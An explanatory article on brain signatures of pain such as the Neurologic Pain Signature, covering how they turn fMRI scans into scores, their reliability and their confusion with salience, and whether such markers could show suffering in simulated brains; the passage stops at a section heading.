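# Brain signatures of pain and fear as evidence of suffering in patients and simulated brains

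## Pain, suffering and the idea of a simulated brain

A brain signature is a statistical model that calculates one number from a brain scan, such as a predicted level of pain. Neuroscientists build pain signatures from scans of volunteers who rate how much a stimulus hurts, and they have built similar models for fear. The most tested of these signatures is the Neurologic Pain Signature, which Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. Much of the interest in these scores is in using them for people who cannot say whether they are in pain, such as newborns and patients with severe brain injuries. A more speculative use would be for a brain that exists only as a computer model. Nobody has built such a model of a whole mammalian brain. If someone did, they would want to know whether it suffered, and a pain score is one of the few tools they could use.

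What they could learn from the score depends on whether it tracks nociception, pain, the unpleasantness of pain, or suffering. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of actual or potential tissue damage, and it can occur without felt pain. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, nerve fibres in the skin still signal the damage and the patient's heart rate may jump, though the patient feels nothing. Pain is the felt experience, such as the ache of a broken wrist. How unpleasant pain is can change separately from how intense it is: some people on morphine report that the pain is about as strong as before but bothers them less. Suffering includes any experience that is bad for the one who has it, so a parent waiting for news of a missing child suffers without bodily pain.

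The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain in 2020, for the first time since 1979. In paraphrase, pain is an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. The resemblance clause covers phantom limb pain, where the injured tissue no longer exists. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then allows exceptions.

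Two of IASP's notes on the definition are relevant to brain signatures. According to one, pain is different from nociception, and activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer pain. According to the other, which does not mention machines, speech is only one way of expressing pain, so a human or an animal who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

### What a scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind most pain signatures, measures nerve activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use oxygen, and within a couple of seconds nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells need. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, slightly disturbs a magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. Fresh blood reduces this disturbance, so the local signal rises a little. Neuroscientists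 call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and it peaks roughly five seconds after the activity that caused it.

The signal is also coarse. A scanner returns one value for each small cube of tissue, often two or three millimetres on a side. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to model whole brains, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report about 16,000 neurons in one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that density, a three-millimetre cube averages over more than 400,000 neurons. Two groups of cells with opposite functions can lie in the same cube, and the scanner returns only one value for both.

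Researchers judge any test built on such data by its sensitivity, the share of painful cases it marks as painful, and its specificity, the share of non-painful cases it marks as non-painful. Suppose they test a signature on 100 scans of people touching a painfully hot plate and 100 scans of the same people touching a warm one. If it marks 90 of the hot scans as painful, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also marks 20 of the warm scans as painful, its specificity is 80%. A specificity figure applies only to the comparison that produced it. A signature that distinguishes hot from warm may still fail to distinguish pain from a sudden loud noise, so researchers have to test that separately.

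### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics. A simulation, in the narrower sense that Zanichelli and colleagues take from earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, only has to match the brain's output, by any method. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory from the same internal trace as the original brain or report that there was none.

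To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve and slice its brain, image the slices, and trace every connection to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. They then write a model with that wiring and tune it until its activity resembles the recordings. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets minimum requirements for an emulation: it must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, give each neuron at least a simple spiking model, and run at the time scale of nerve impulses. A model that meets these requirements is worth testing for accuracy, but it may not be accurate.

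The neuron counts below also come from the website. The other entries come from the 2025 report, except the model of a column of mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described in May 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple sensing in a simulated body |
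| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Images of the whole brain; tracing and correction unfinished in 2025 | Single circuits, such as one that controls eye position |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain models with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Regions only, such as a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
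| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Near-full-size runs with simplified neurons, as tests of computer hardware |

Work on the fly has advanced the most since the report appeared. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, which is more than the table gives, because it covers the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) as well as the brain, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* explains.

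Recording the activity of neurons lags behind mapping their connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. In mice, the record was around a million cells, or some 1% of the brain. Activity recordings matter because a wiring map leaves much about how a brain works undetermined. Even in the worm, an experiment that stimulated neurons and tracked the effects across 23,433 pairs found that signals often travel differently from what the connectome predicts. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly, and a few decades for a human brain.

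### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, appeared to have beaten those estimates. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body. A video showed the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating.

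Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes an integration of existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. The model neurons are simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, but the model uses only a handful of them. These steer separate controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a fly's movements. The company calls the visual input somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

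Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that the brain model Eon started from gave every neuron the same electrical properties and scaled all connections by one constant, found by trial and error. This seems to conflict with the requirement to distinguish cell types. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

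The same article describes a control experiment that should worry anyone who judges a simulated animal by its movements. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them. The fly walked even though a worm's brain has no circuits for six legs, so the training must have supplied the gait.

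A lack of behaviour can also mislead. In Eon's brain model, neurons that respond to a looming object activate neurons that trigger escape, but the team had not yet built escape into the virtual body. An observer would therefore not see the fly react to an approaching threat, even if those neurons were active.

### Why look at the neurons

An unfinished emulation of a mammal would pose the same difficulty with more at stake. It might have no face to grimace with, no limb to pull away and no working speech. Sandberg, a philosopher who trained as a computational neuroscientist, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that people may not know whether software can suffer until they can ask a human emulation. But he expects animal emulations to come first, and he warns that flawed scans may leave the first human ones brain-damaged. So for years, the emulations whose suffering is in question could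 be unable to answer.

Programmers could read every neuron in a simulated brain at every moment, which no doctor can do with a patient. A marker that used this activity to determine whether the brain was in pain would provide the evidence that speech and behaviour can't. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reviews the worry behind this interest, which is that researchers might accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale and fail to stop it because they have no way to detect it.

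In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes a principle that doesn't require a way to detect suffering, which he calls the principle of assuming the most. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that people should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg suggests that researchers could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model.

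Sandberg's principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty and doesn't claim that emulations feel. He acknowledges that if it is wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, laboratories could end up maintaining many such "patients" at great expense and with no prospect of a cure. The principle also works best for faithful copies, because what hurts a mouse is a fair guide to what would hurt an exact emulation of it, but a much poorer guide to what would hurt a model with half the circuits missing. Gizmodo presented Sandberg's proposal alongside an argument that the first conscious machines would probably have serious deficits of this kind, would experience those deficits, and would have no one to represent them on an ethics committee. The principle doesn't determine whether an emulation is in pain at a particular moment, so a researcher who gave an emulated mouse a virtual painkiller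 would still need another way to tell whether it had worked.

### Could an emulation feel anything?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it produces. On this view, pain is a role that neurons happen to fill, and anything else that fully filled that role would also be in pain. Chomanski quotes a similar argument from Tyler Bancroft, who reasons that consciousness is a property or product of the brain, that the brain works through the combined activity of its cells, that the cells obey the laws of physics and so can be described mathematically to any desired precision, and that computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes only that people must take seriously the possibility that such a simulation would be conscious. Functionalists often add a thought experiment in which the neurons in a living brain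 are replaced one by one with devices that send the same signals at the same times, until no neurons remain. The person goes on talking and wincing as before, and it is hard to say which replacement would have ended the pain.

Their opponents reply that simulating a process doesn't make it happen, just as a computer model of a storm produces no rain. Some think the missing ingredient is biological. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, raises the possibility that consciousness depends on the particular hardware of neurons, including the constant conversion of information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copied only which neurons fire, and when, would leave out something consciousness requires. Others point to physical causal structure. According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, experience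 depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another. The transistors in an ordinary computer influence one another in much the same limited way whatever program is running, so on this theory even a perfect emulation of a brain on such a machine would feel next to nothing.

In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to Mandelbaum's point about biology by saying that everyone who discusses emulation already accepts that it may have to copy structure inside neurons, and that more detail means more work and a later arrival. This is a good answer if the biology matters because of what it does, since a more detailed model could do the same. But it doesn't address the view that no program, however detailed, has the right physical make-up.

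Asking a human emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the dispute between functionalists and their opponents. Both would predict that an emulation that reproduced the workings of the original brain would say yes. Brain signatures have the same limitation, because an emulation that copied the activity of a brain in pain would copy the pattern that the signature looks for, whether or not it felt pain. No score can therefore show that emulations are capable of suffering. Neuroscientists can still investigate whether the markers they have developed in living people would show suffering in an emulation if it could suffer, though that question is difficult too.

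## How a pain signature turns a brain scan into a score

Wager, Atlas and colleagues built the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) from brain scans of 20 healthy volunteers, taken while a device heated a patch of skin on the left forearm (*An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, 2013). The researchers set four levels of heat for each person: one that was warm but not painful (about 41°C on average) and three that were painful (about 43°C, 45°C and 47°C on average). Each volunteer completed 12 trials at each level. In each trial, volunteers waited eight seconds after a warning cue, felt the heat for ten seconds, and then had four seconds to recall the sensation and rate it on a nine-point scale.

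### From scans to weights

A single trial gives a very noisy picture of the brain, so the team first averaged the 12 trials at each heat level. This produced four activity maps per volunteer, 80 in all, each paired with that person's average rating at that level. Each map shows how far the signal in every voxel (a small cube of tissue that the scanner measures) rose or fell from baseline during the heat.

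The team then kept only the regions marked as relevant in NeuroSynth, a database that pools published imaging results. Choosing the regions in advance reduced the risk of picking ones that fitted these 20 people by chance. Activity outside those regions therefore has no effect on the score.

Even within these regions, each map contained thousands of voxels, and the team had only 80 ratings to learn from. An ordinary regression with so many free weights could reproduce all 80 ratings exactly and still fail on the next volunteer, because it would have fitted the noise as well. The method the team chose, LASSO-PCR, reduces this risk in two stages. Principal components analysis finds patterns of voxels that rise and fall together across the maps, and describes each map by how strongly it contains each pattern. Eighty maps can yield at most 79 such patterns, or components, which is far fewer than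 the number of voxels. The regression then predicts pain from the components, and the LASSO part adds a penalty for large coefficients. The fitted coefficients, b₁, b₂ and so on, are those that make this total as small as possible:

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

A larger λ pushes the coefficients of uninformative components to exactly zero. Each component is a weighted mixture of voxels, so the team could convert the remaining coefficients back into one weight per voxel.

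To test whether the method worked on new people, the researchers trained it 20 times, each time on 19 volunteers, and predicted the ratings of the one left out. The predictions were off by an average of just under one point on the nine-point scale. Their correlation with the real ratings was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The largest positive weights are in regions such as the thalamus, the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Some of these are main targets of the nerve pathways that carry signals of tissue damage. Activity in voxels with negative weights lowers the score. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, note that these voxels are mostly in regions without a strong link to nociception, which other research connects with emotional, social and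 self-related processes. A weight reflects how useful a voxel was for prediction, and a voxel can be useful without helping to produce the pain.

### The score

Once the weights are fixed, scoring a new scan is simple arithmetic. The computer multiplies the activity in each voxel by that voxel's weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w is a voxel's weight, a is its activity, and n is the number of voxels. This calculation is a dot product. The example below uses a brain with four voxels. Its weights and activities are invented, but the threshold, 1.40, is the one that best separated painful heat from warmth in the 20 volunteers.

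| Voxel | Weight | Activity during a burn | Contribution | Activity during a loud bang | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **2.00** | | **1.46** |

Both scores are above 1.40, so the test would classify the bang as painful. Half of the burn's score comes from voxel 1, while more than two thirds of the bang's score comes from voxel 3, which might respond to anything startling. Someone who saw only the totals would not know that the underlying patterns differ.

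The total also grows with the strength of the activity. If a louder bang doubled every activity value, its score would be 2.92, well above the burn's, although the pattern's shape would be unchanged. Researchers can remove this effect by dividing the dot product by the size of the list of weights and by the size of the list of activities, where a list's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result, called cosine similarity, depends only on the pattern's shape. It is 0.89 for the burn and 0.72 for the bang at either volume. Han and colleagues tried both formulas on real data, along with a third based on correlation, and found no significant difference in how well they predicted pain or how repeatable their scores were. They reported the dot product because most earlier papers had used it.

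### The four studies of 2013

Wager and colleagues evaluated the signature in four studies with 114 people in total, including the original 20. In threshold tests, they classified a scan as painful if its score exceeded a fixed cutoff. In forced-choice tests, they compared two scans of the same person and classified the one with the higher score as more painful. The table gives the main results of the first three studies. In the two rows without pain, sensitivity is the share of scans in the first condition that exceeded the cutoff.

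| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity (threshold) | Specificity (threshold) | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and waiting for it | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | Painful heat and recalling it | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 (33 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | Strong and mild warmth | 56% | 100% | 100% |
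| 3 (40 people) | Painful heat and warmth | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | Painful heat and a photo of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | Photos of an ex-partner and of a friend | 27% | 88% | 56% |

Study 2 provides the best evidence that the score tracks what people feel as well as how hot the device is. The volunteers received 75 stimuli at six temperatures and said after each one whether it had hurt. Among the painful stimuli, higher scores went with higher pain ratings even after the analysis controlled for temperature. Among the merely warm ones, the link with ratings was weak and disappeared after the same correction. However, the forced-choice test separated strong from mild warmth in every volunteer, although neither hurt. Because this test always picks one scan as more painful, perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that anybody was in pain.

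Everyone in Study 3 had recently been through a romantic breakup and still felt intensely rejected. In the scanner, they looked at photos of the ex-partner and of a close friend, and in separate trials they felt painful heat or warmth. The ex-partner's photo activated many of the same regions as the heat, including parts of the insula and thalamus. But the signature did little better than chance at distinguishing the two photos, and it scored the heat higher than the ex-partner's photo in 95% of people. When the team calculated the score from single regions that both experiences activated, it still distinguished heat from rejection with an average accuracy of 78%, so the fine pattern of activity within a region carried information that was missing from the region's overall activity.

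The threshold test did worse, marking 27% of the ex-partner scans (about 11 of the 40) as painful with a cutoff of 1.40. A researcher who had one of those scans and no second scan for comparison would have concluded that the person was in physical pain.

Forced choice is more accurate than a fixed cutoff because people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to pain. Suppose Ana scores 2.3 during painful heat and 1.6 during warmth, while Ben scores 1.2 and 0.5. A cutoff of 1.40 misclassifies Ana's warmth as pain and Ben's pain as warmth. Comparing each person's two scores gets both people right, because whatever raises all of Ana's scores doesn't change which one is higher. But forced choice requires a second scan from the same person in a known state, and a patient in constant pain can't provide a pain-free one.

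The size of the BOLD signal also depends on the strength of the scanner's magnet. Study 2 used a 3-tesla magnet and the other studies used a 1.5-tesla one, so the team estimated the cutoff again from the new data and got 1.32 instead of 1.40. The 93% figures in Study 2 therefore come from a cutoff chosen on the same scans it classified. Study 3 was a harder test because it applied the old cutoff unchanged to new people, and specificity for warmth was only 78%. Some of the drop may be due to noisier maps, because each person had 8 trials per condition instead of 12.

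In Study 4, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, while the device heated their arms. They knew about one infusion, but before the other, the researchers told them they would get no drug. The signature response fell by 53% at the highest concentration, and the drop was the same in both cases, so expectations can't explain it. It is less clear whether the score tracked pain or nociception, because opioids reduce both.

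The team did not claim the signature was ready for use with patients. They had not tested it on clinical pain, and they warned that it couldn't be used to rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain. So if someone differs from the healthy volunteers, a low score is weak evidence that they are free of pain.

### Repeating the measurement

Han and colleagues later applied the signature to eight further studies of heat pain, with 295 healthy people and almost 16,000 single trials, none of which had been used to build it. Within a person, scores rose and fell with pain ratings, with an effect size of 1.45, which they call "very large" (the threshold is 1.2). This effect size measures how consistently the correlation between scores and ratings was positive from one person to the next. The correlations themselves were modest, averaging between 0.14 and 0.35 depending on the study, so the score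 on any one trial was a poor guide to the pain on that trial, even though almost everyone showed a positive correlation.

Signatures predict pain ratings much better when trials are averaged. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, the NPS and a second signature together explained about 26% of the variation in ratings across single trials, but 89% across averages of 25 trials with similar ratings. In *Decoding pain*, Lee, Lee and Woo (2024) found in a study of 124 people that heavy averaging worked best for testing a model, but less averaging was better for training it, because averaging also removes variation that the model could learn from. They also surveyed 57 papers on pain models and counted 129 models but only 44 tests on independent data.

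Comparisons between people are much weaker. In the eight studies, people with higher average scores did not reliably report more pain. The correlation was statistically significant in only one study, the smallest, with 17 people. If Ana scores higher during one stimulus than during another, the first probably hurt her more, but a higher score than Ben's is only weak evidence that she is in more pain than he is. Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp have the same weakness, according to *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*.

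Part of the problem could be that the score is unstable, so Han's team measured how consistently people rank on it when the test is repeated. They used the intraclass correlation, the usual statistic for this, which is near 1 if differences between people persist and near 0 if they are mostly noise. It averaged 0.84 between two halves of the same scanning session, with about 70 trials per person, and 0.74 between sessions about five days apart, with 30 trials each. Over a month it was 0.46 in 40 patients with chronic back pain, but they had only five trials per session. Han's team thinks the small number of trials is the more likely reason for the low figure.

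Han and colleagues estimate that NPS scores need at least 60 trials to reach excellent reliability, while pain ratings reach it after one. With the timing of the original study, 60 trials would last more than 20 minutes, and the researchers would have to hurt the person 60 times. Noise can't fully explain why the score compares people poorly, because it was stable within a day and still was a weak guide to who felt more pain. Han and colleagues conclude that scores and ratings vary between people for different reasons, and that the NPS shouldn't replace a person's report.

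### Beyond heat

The signature was trained on heat applied to the forearm, but in later studies it also responded to painful pressure, electric shocks and stimulation of internal organs. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports forced-choice accuracy of 87% for pain in the stomach, 93% and 97% in two studies of rectal discomfort, and 100% for pain in the oesophagus. Some of these studies compared the stimulus with rest, however, which is an easy comparison. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* found that the signature's response also rises when people tap their fingers or struggle to breathe.

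In *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025), Nold, Tinnermann and colleagues gave 39 people heat on the forearm and pressure from an inflatable cuff on the upper arm. Each stimulus lasted about 17 seconds, and the researchers adjusted both types to reach 30, 50 and 70 on a 100-point pain scale. On average, the volunteers rated heat and pressure as equally painful. But as intensity increased, NPS scores changed differently for heat than for pressure, and the strongest heat produced the highest scores.

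Some of the gap in scores may reflect a real gap in pain, because the volunteers rated the strongest heat as more painful than the strongest pressure, despite the adjustment. The authors also consider a bias towards heat possible, because researchers developed the signature mainly with heat and it may capture pressure less accurately.

At the highest intensity, the score for pressure pain peaked in the first half of the stimulus, and the score for heat pain peaked in the second half. This partly matches how the pain felt. When ten other people rated their pain continuously outside the scanner, pressure pain rose quickly and then stayed level, while heat pain kept building. Because the scores peak at different times, the choice of time window can change which of two stimuli scores higher. For pain that starts and stops without warning, researchers wouldn't know in advance which window to use.

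### Including the spinal cord

Signals of tissue damage from the body pass through the spinal cord before they reach the brain, but the NPS uses only brain scans. Scanning both together is difficult because the cord is thin, lies next to bone and moves with every heartbeat. In December 2025, Lin, Guo and colleagues published a model built on such combined scans (*A corticospinal signature for interindividual pain sensitivity*). Unlike the NPS, it predicts how sensitive a person is to pain. This sensitivity varies so widely that a stimulus that is unbearable for one person may be barely noticeable to another, according to *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*.

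The model uses scans of people lying still, with no painful stimulus. The scanner records activity in 139 regions across the brain, the brainstem and the neck portion of the spinal cord. For each of the 9,591 pairs of regions, the researchers calculated how closely the two signals moved together after removing what they shared with other regions. They then used a method related to LASSO to predict, from these connections, the temperature at which heat began to hurt each of 54 volunteers. Only 29 connections had nonzero weights in the final model. The strongest was between areas that control movement and the front of the spinal cord in the neck.

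In the training group, predicted and measured sensitivity correlated at 0.71. In 36 new people the correlation fell to 0.45, and the predictions accounted for 18% of the variation in measured sensitivity. A model the team trained on the brain alone did far worse. The full model's predictions also correlated with pain scores in 22 patients with diabetes and chronic pain (0.49) and in 24 with pain from shingles (0.64). Both patient groups were small, but most comparable models failed in them.

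A high score on this model means that a person is likely to feel pain easily, not that they are in pain now. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern changes during pain. It distinguished painful heat from a cool 25°C sensation in 74% of 38 people, where guessing would give 50%. Painful heat also grabs more attention than mild coolness, so this comparison alone can't establish that the model responds to pain in particular.

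A second model from the same research group is closer in purpose to the NPS. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Corticospinal Model Offers New Way to Predict Pain* (2026) describes a pattern across the brain and spinal cord, trained on heat pain, that predicts how much a stimulus hurts. The pattern also worked for electrical pain, tracked volunteers' relief from electrical nerve stimulation, and outperformed models that used data from only the brain or only the spinal cord. It did not predict how strong an itch was or how people rated the pain of others they were watching.

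The itch result is encouraging, but a score could still rise whenever someone itches, even if it is unrelated to how bad the itch is. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare the level of the score during itch and during pain. Models of this type also need data from the spinal cord, so nobody could apply them unchanged to an emulation of a brain alone.

### Decoders fitted to one patient

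All of these signatures rely on a brain pattern that people share. Chronic pain is hard to measure this way because it often has no external trigger that researchers can switch on and off, and it may depend on brain processes that differ from patient to patient. For their 2026 paper, *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues instead collected a very large amount of data from two women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The women came in for 23 and 28 scanning sessions over more than half a year. They used a trackball to report continuously how much pain they were in during three ten-minute runs per session.

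This model uses connections between brain regions as its features, rather than activity in single voxels. For every pair of regions, the researchers multiplied the two standardised signals at each moment, so the product is high when both signals are above or both are below their own averages. They fed these products into LASSO-PCR, the method that produced the NPS, but trained a separate model for each woman and tested it on sessions left out of its training.

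Predicted and reported pain correlated at 0.40 for the first woman and 0.51 for the second over one-minute periods, and at 0.61 and 0.65 over whole sessions. The researchers also split each woman's sessions into a high-pain half and a low-pain half. A session picked at random from the high-pain half would score higher than one picked at random from the low-pain half 87% of the time for the first woman and 93% for the second.

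Neither model worked on the other woman. The first model depended heavily on regions involved in memory, such as the hippocampus, and the second on regions involved in movement and touch. An earlier signature for sustained pain, designed to work across people, failed for both women. Lee and colleagues caution against concluding that each patient's pain has its own location in the brain. They did not test whether the models were specific to pain, so the models could be tracking anything that rises and falls with a woman's pain, including memory, attention or the effort of judging how much it hurts. With only two patients, they also couldn't tell whether there are subtypes of patients who share a pattern.

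The amount of data also matters. One woman's model needed at least eight sessions, and the other's six, before minute-by-minute predictions became reliable. Earlier long-term studies of chronic pain typically had four or five sessions. A third patient completed 12 sessions, but her model performed poorly. Models trained on only the first 12 sessions of the other two women also failed, perhaps because those sessions did not cover enough of the variation in their pain. Each session took nearly two hours of scanning, according to *Intensive longitudinal brain imaging reveals personalized signatures of chronic pain* (Lee and Woo, 2026).

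Training the models required both hours of scanning and the women's own continuous ratings, so researchers couldn't train one in the same way for a patient who has never been able to report pain.

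## Why the pain matrix also responds to surprise

The brain regions with the largest positive weights in the NPS include the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. They belong to the pain matrix, the set of regions that usually respond to painful stimuli. Many researchers have taken activity there as a sign of pain, but critics reply that the same regions respond to almost any salient stimulus, meaning one that captures attention, whether or not it hurts. If so, a signature built on these regions could give a high score to someone who is startled but not in pain.

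### From neuromatrix to pain matrix

The name "pain matrix" comes from a theory that covered much more than pain. In 1989 the psychologist Ronald Melzack introduced the "neuromatrix" to explain phantom limbs. Some people with a completely severed spinal cord still feel pain in their legs, although no signal from the legs can reach the brain through the cord. Melzack concluded that the brain can produce every quality of bodily feeling without input from the body, and that a stimulus may trigger the pattern of activity behind a feeling but the brain generates the pattern (*Pain and the Neuromatrix in the Brain*).

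Melzack proposed that a large network, with loops between the thalamus, the cortex and the limbic system (regions involved in emotion), produces a continuous pattern of nerve impulses that a person experiences as having a body. Injury, touch and psychological stress all change this pattern, and pain is one of many feelings the network can produce. Other areas, which Melzack called the sentient neural hub, convert the pattern into awareness. Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, complains that Melzack never explained how they do this.

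According to *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the “pain matrix”* (Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues, 2011), imaging researchers later added the word "pain" to the network's name. When volunteers felt heat or pricks in a scanner, much the same regions responded each time, usually more strongly when the pain was worse. Some researchers thought pain arose from the whole pattern of activity. Others thought each region had a separate job, with the somatosensory cortices registering a pain's location and intensity and the anterior cingulate cortex registering its unpleasantness. Both groups treated the network as specific to pain, a claim Melzack had never made. By 2011, people had already used such brain responses as medico-legal evidence.

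### Separating the response from the pain

A stronger burn hurts more and also stands out more from everything else a person is feeling. A correlation between brain activity and pain therefore can't show whether the activity follows the pain or how much the burn stands out. *The Pain Matrix Reloaded*, by Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, reviews experiments that changed one without changing the other. Most used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG detects changes in brain activity much faster than fMRI but locates them much less precisely.

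In one experiment, volunteers received three identical laser pulses, one second apart. The brain's response to the first pulse was closely related to how much it hurt. The second and third pulses hurt just as much, but the responses to them were much smaller. The response seems to have shrunk because people knew when the next pulse was coming. When researchers varied the interval at random, the response to a repeated pulse stayed large even a quarter of a second after the previous one, which suggests that the smaller responses were not due to neurons needing time to recover.

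Another team gave a visual warning before each laser pulse and varied the wait. Longer waits made the pulse hurt more but didn't increase the brain response, while unpredictable waits did increase it. In a third experiment, most pulses landed on one part of the hand, but 17% landed on another part at the same intensity. These unexpected pulses produced larger brain responses and slowed people's reactions to a light that followed, as if the pulses had drawn attention away from it. Sleep deprivation weakened the brain response but tended to make the pain worse.

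Legrain and colleagues conclude that most of the response comes from a system that detects salient events, particularly ones that might threaten the body, and directs attention to them. They accept that some neurons respond only to painful stimuli, but argue that EEG and fMRI can't separate the contribution of these neurons from that of the many neurons that respond to several senses.

### Laser, touch, light and sound

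To find out how much of the fMRI response is specific to pain, Mouraux and colleagues gave 14 volunteers four kinds of brief stimulus. A laser pulse on the top of the right foot caused a painful prick. A weak electric pulse at the ankle caused tingling without pain. The other two were a loud tone and a bright white disc on a screen above the foot. The stimuli came in an unpredictable order, 10 to 19 seconds apart, and each volunteer received 32 of each kind.

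After each of the four scanning runs, the volunteers rated how salient each kind of stimulus was, on a scale from "not salient" to "extremely salient". The researchers had explained salience to them as the ability to capture attention. The average rating was 6.1 for the painful laser and between 5.0 and 5.2 for the three painless stimuli, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stimuli were therefore roughly matched for salience.

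The team classified a voxel as shared if all four stimuli activated it significantly. Shared voxels accounted for most of the response in the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the thalamus. The part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the foot responded to the laser and the electric pulse, but not to the disc or the tone. Only a few small patches responded to the laser alone. Most were at the edges of the shared areas, where the response to the laser could have been the only one to reach significance because it was slightly stronger than the others.

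The laser produced larger average responses than the non-painful stimuli in several of these regions. But the size of the response rose with salience ratings, whichever sense was involved. Salience accounted for about half of the variation in the anterior cingulate cortex and 38% in the secondary somatosensory cortex. When volunteers found the laser less salient than the other stimuli, it also produced a smaller response.

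The volunteers' expectation of another laser pulse can't fully explain why the disc and the tone activated these regions. In a second experiment, 14 men heard 576 sounds and received no painful stimuli. Of these sounds, 70% were the same tone, 15% were a higher tone that the men had to answer by pressing a button, and 15% were odd noises such as a whistle. The rare sounds produced stronger responses than the common tone in a network that largely overlapped with the shared areas from the first experiment.

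The results agree with earlier fMRI experiments by another group, described in *The Pain Matrix Reloaded*, in which the insula and cingulate cortex responded to a change in a stream of stimuli, whether people saw, heard or felt it. The EEG study *Nociceptive laser-evoked brain potentials do not reflect nociceptive-specific neural activity* (2009) had already used laser pulses to challenge the idea of a pain-specific response.

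Painful stimuli and touch can activate different neurons within the same voxel. Mouraux and colleagues acknowledge that, in animals, neurons that respond to painful stimuli are scattered among neurons that respond to touch. Salience ratings explained only about half of the variation in the anterior cingulate cortex's response. The volunteers rated salience but not pain, so the experiment can't show whether pain ratings would have predicted the response to the laser better.

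### Two people who cannot feel pain

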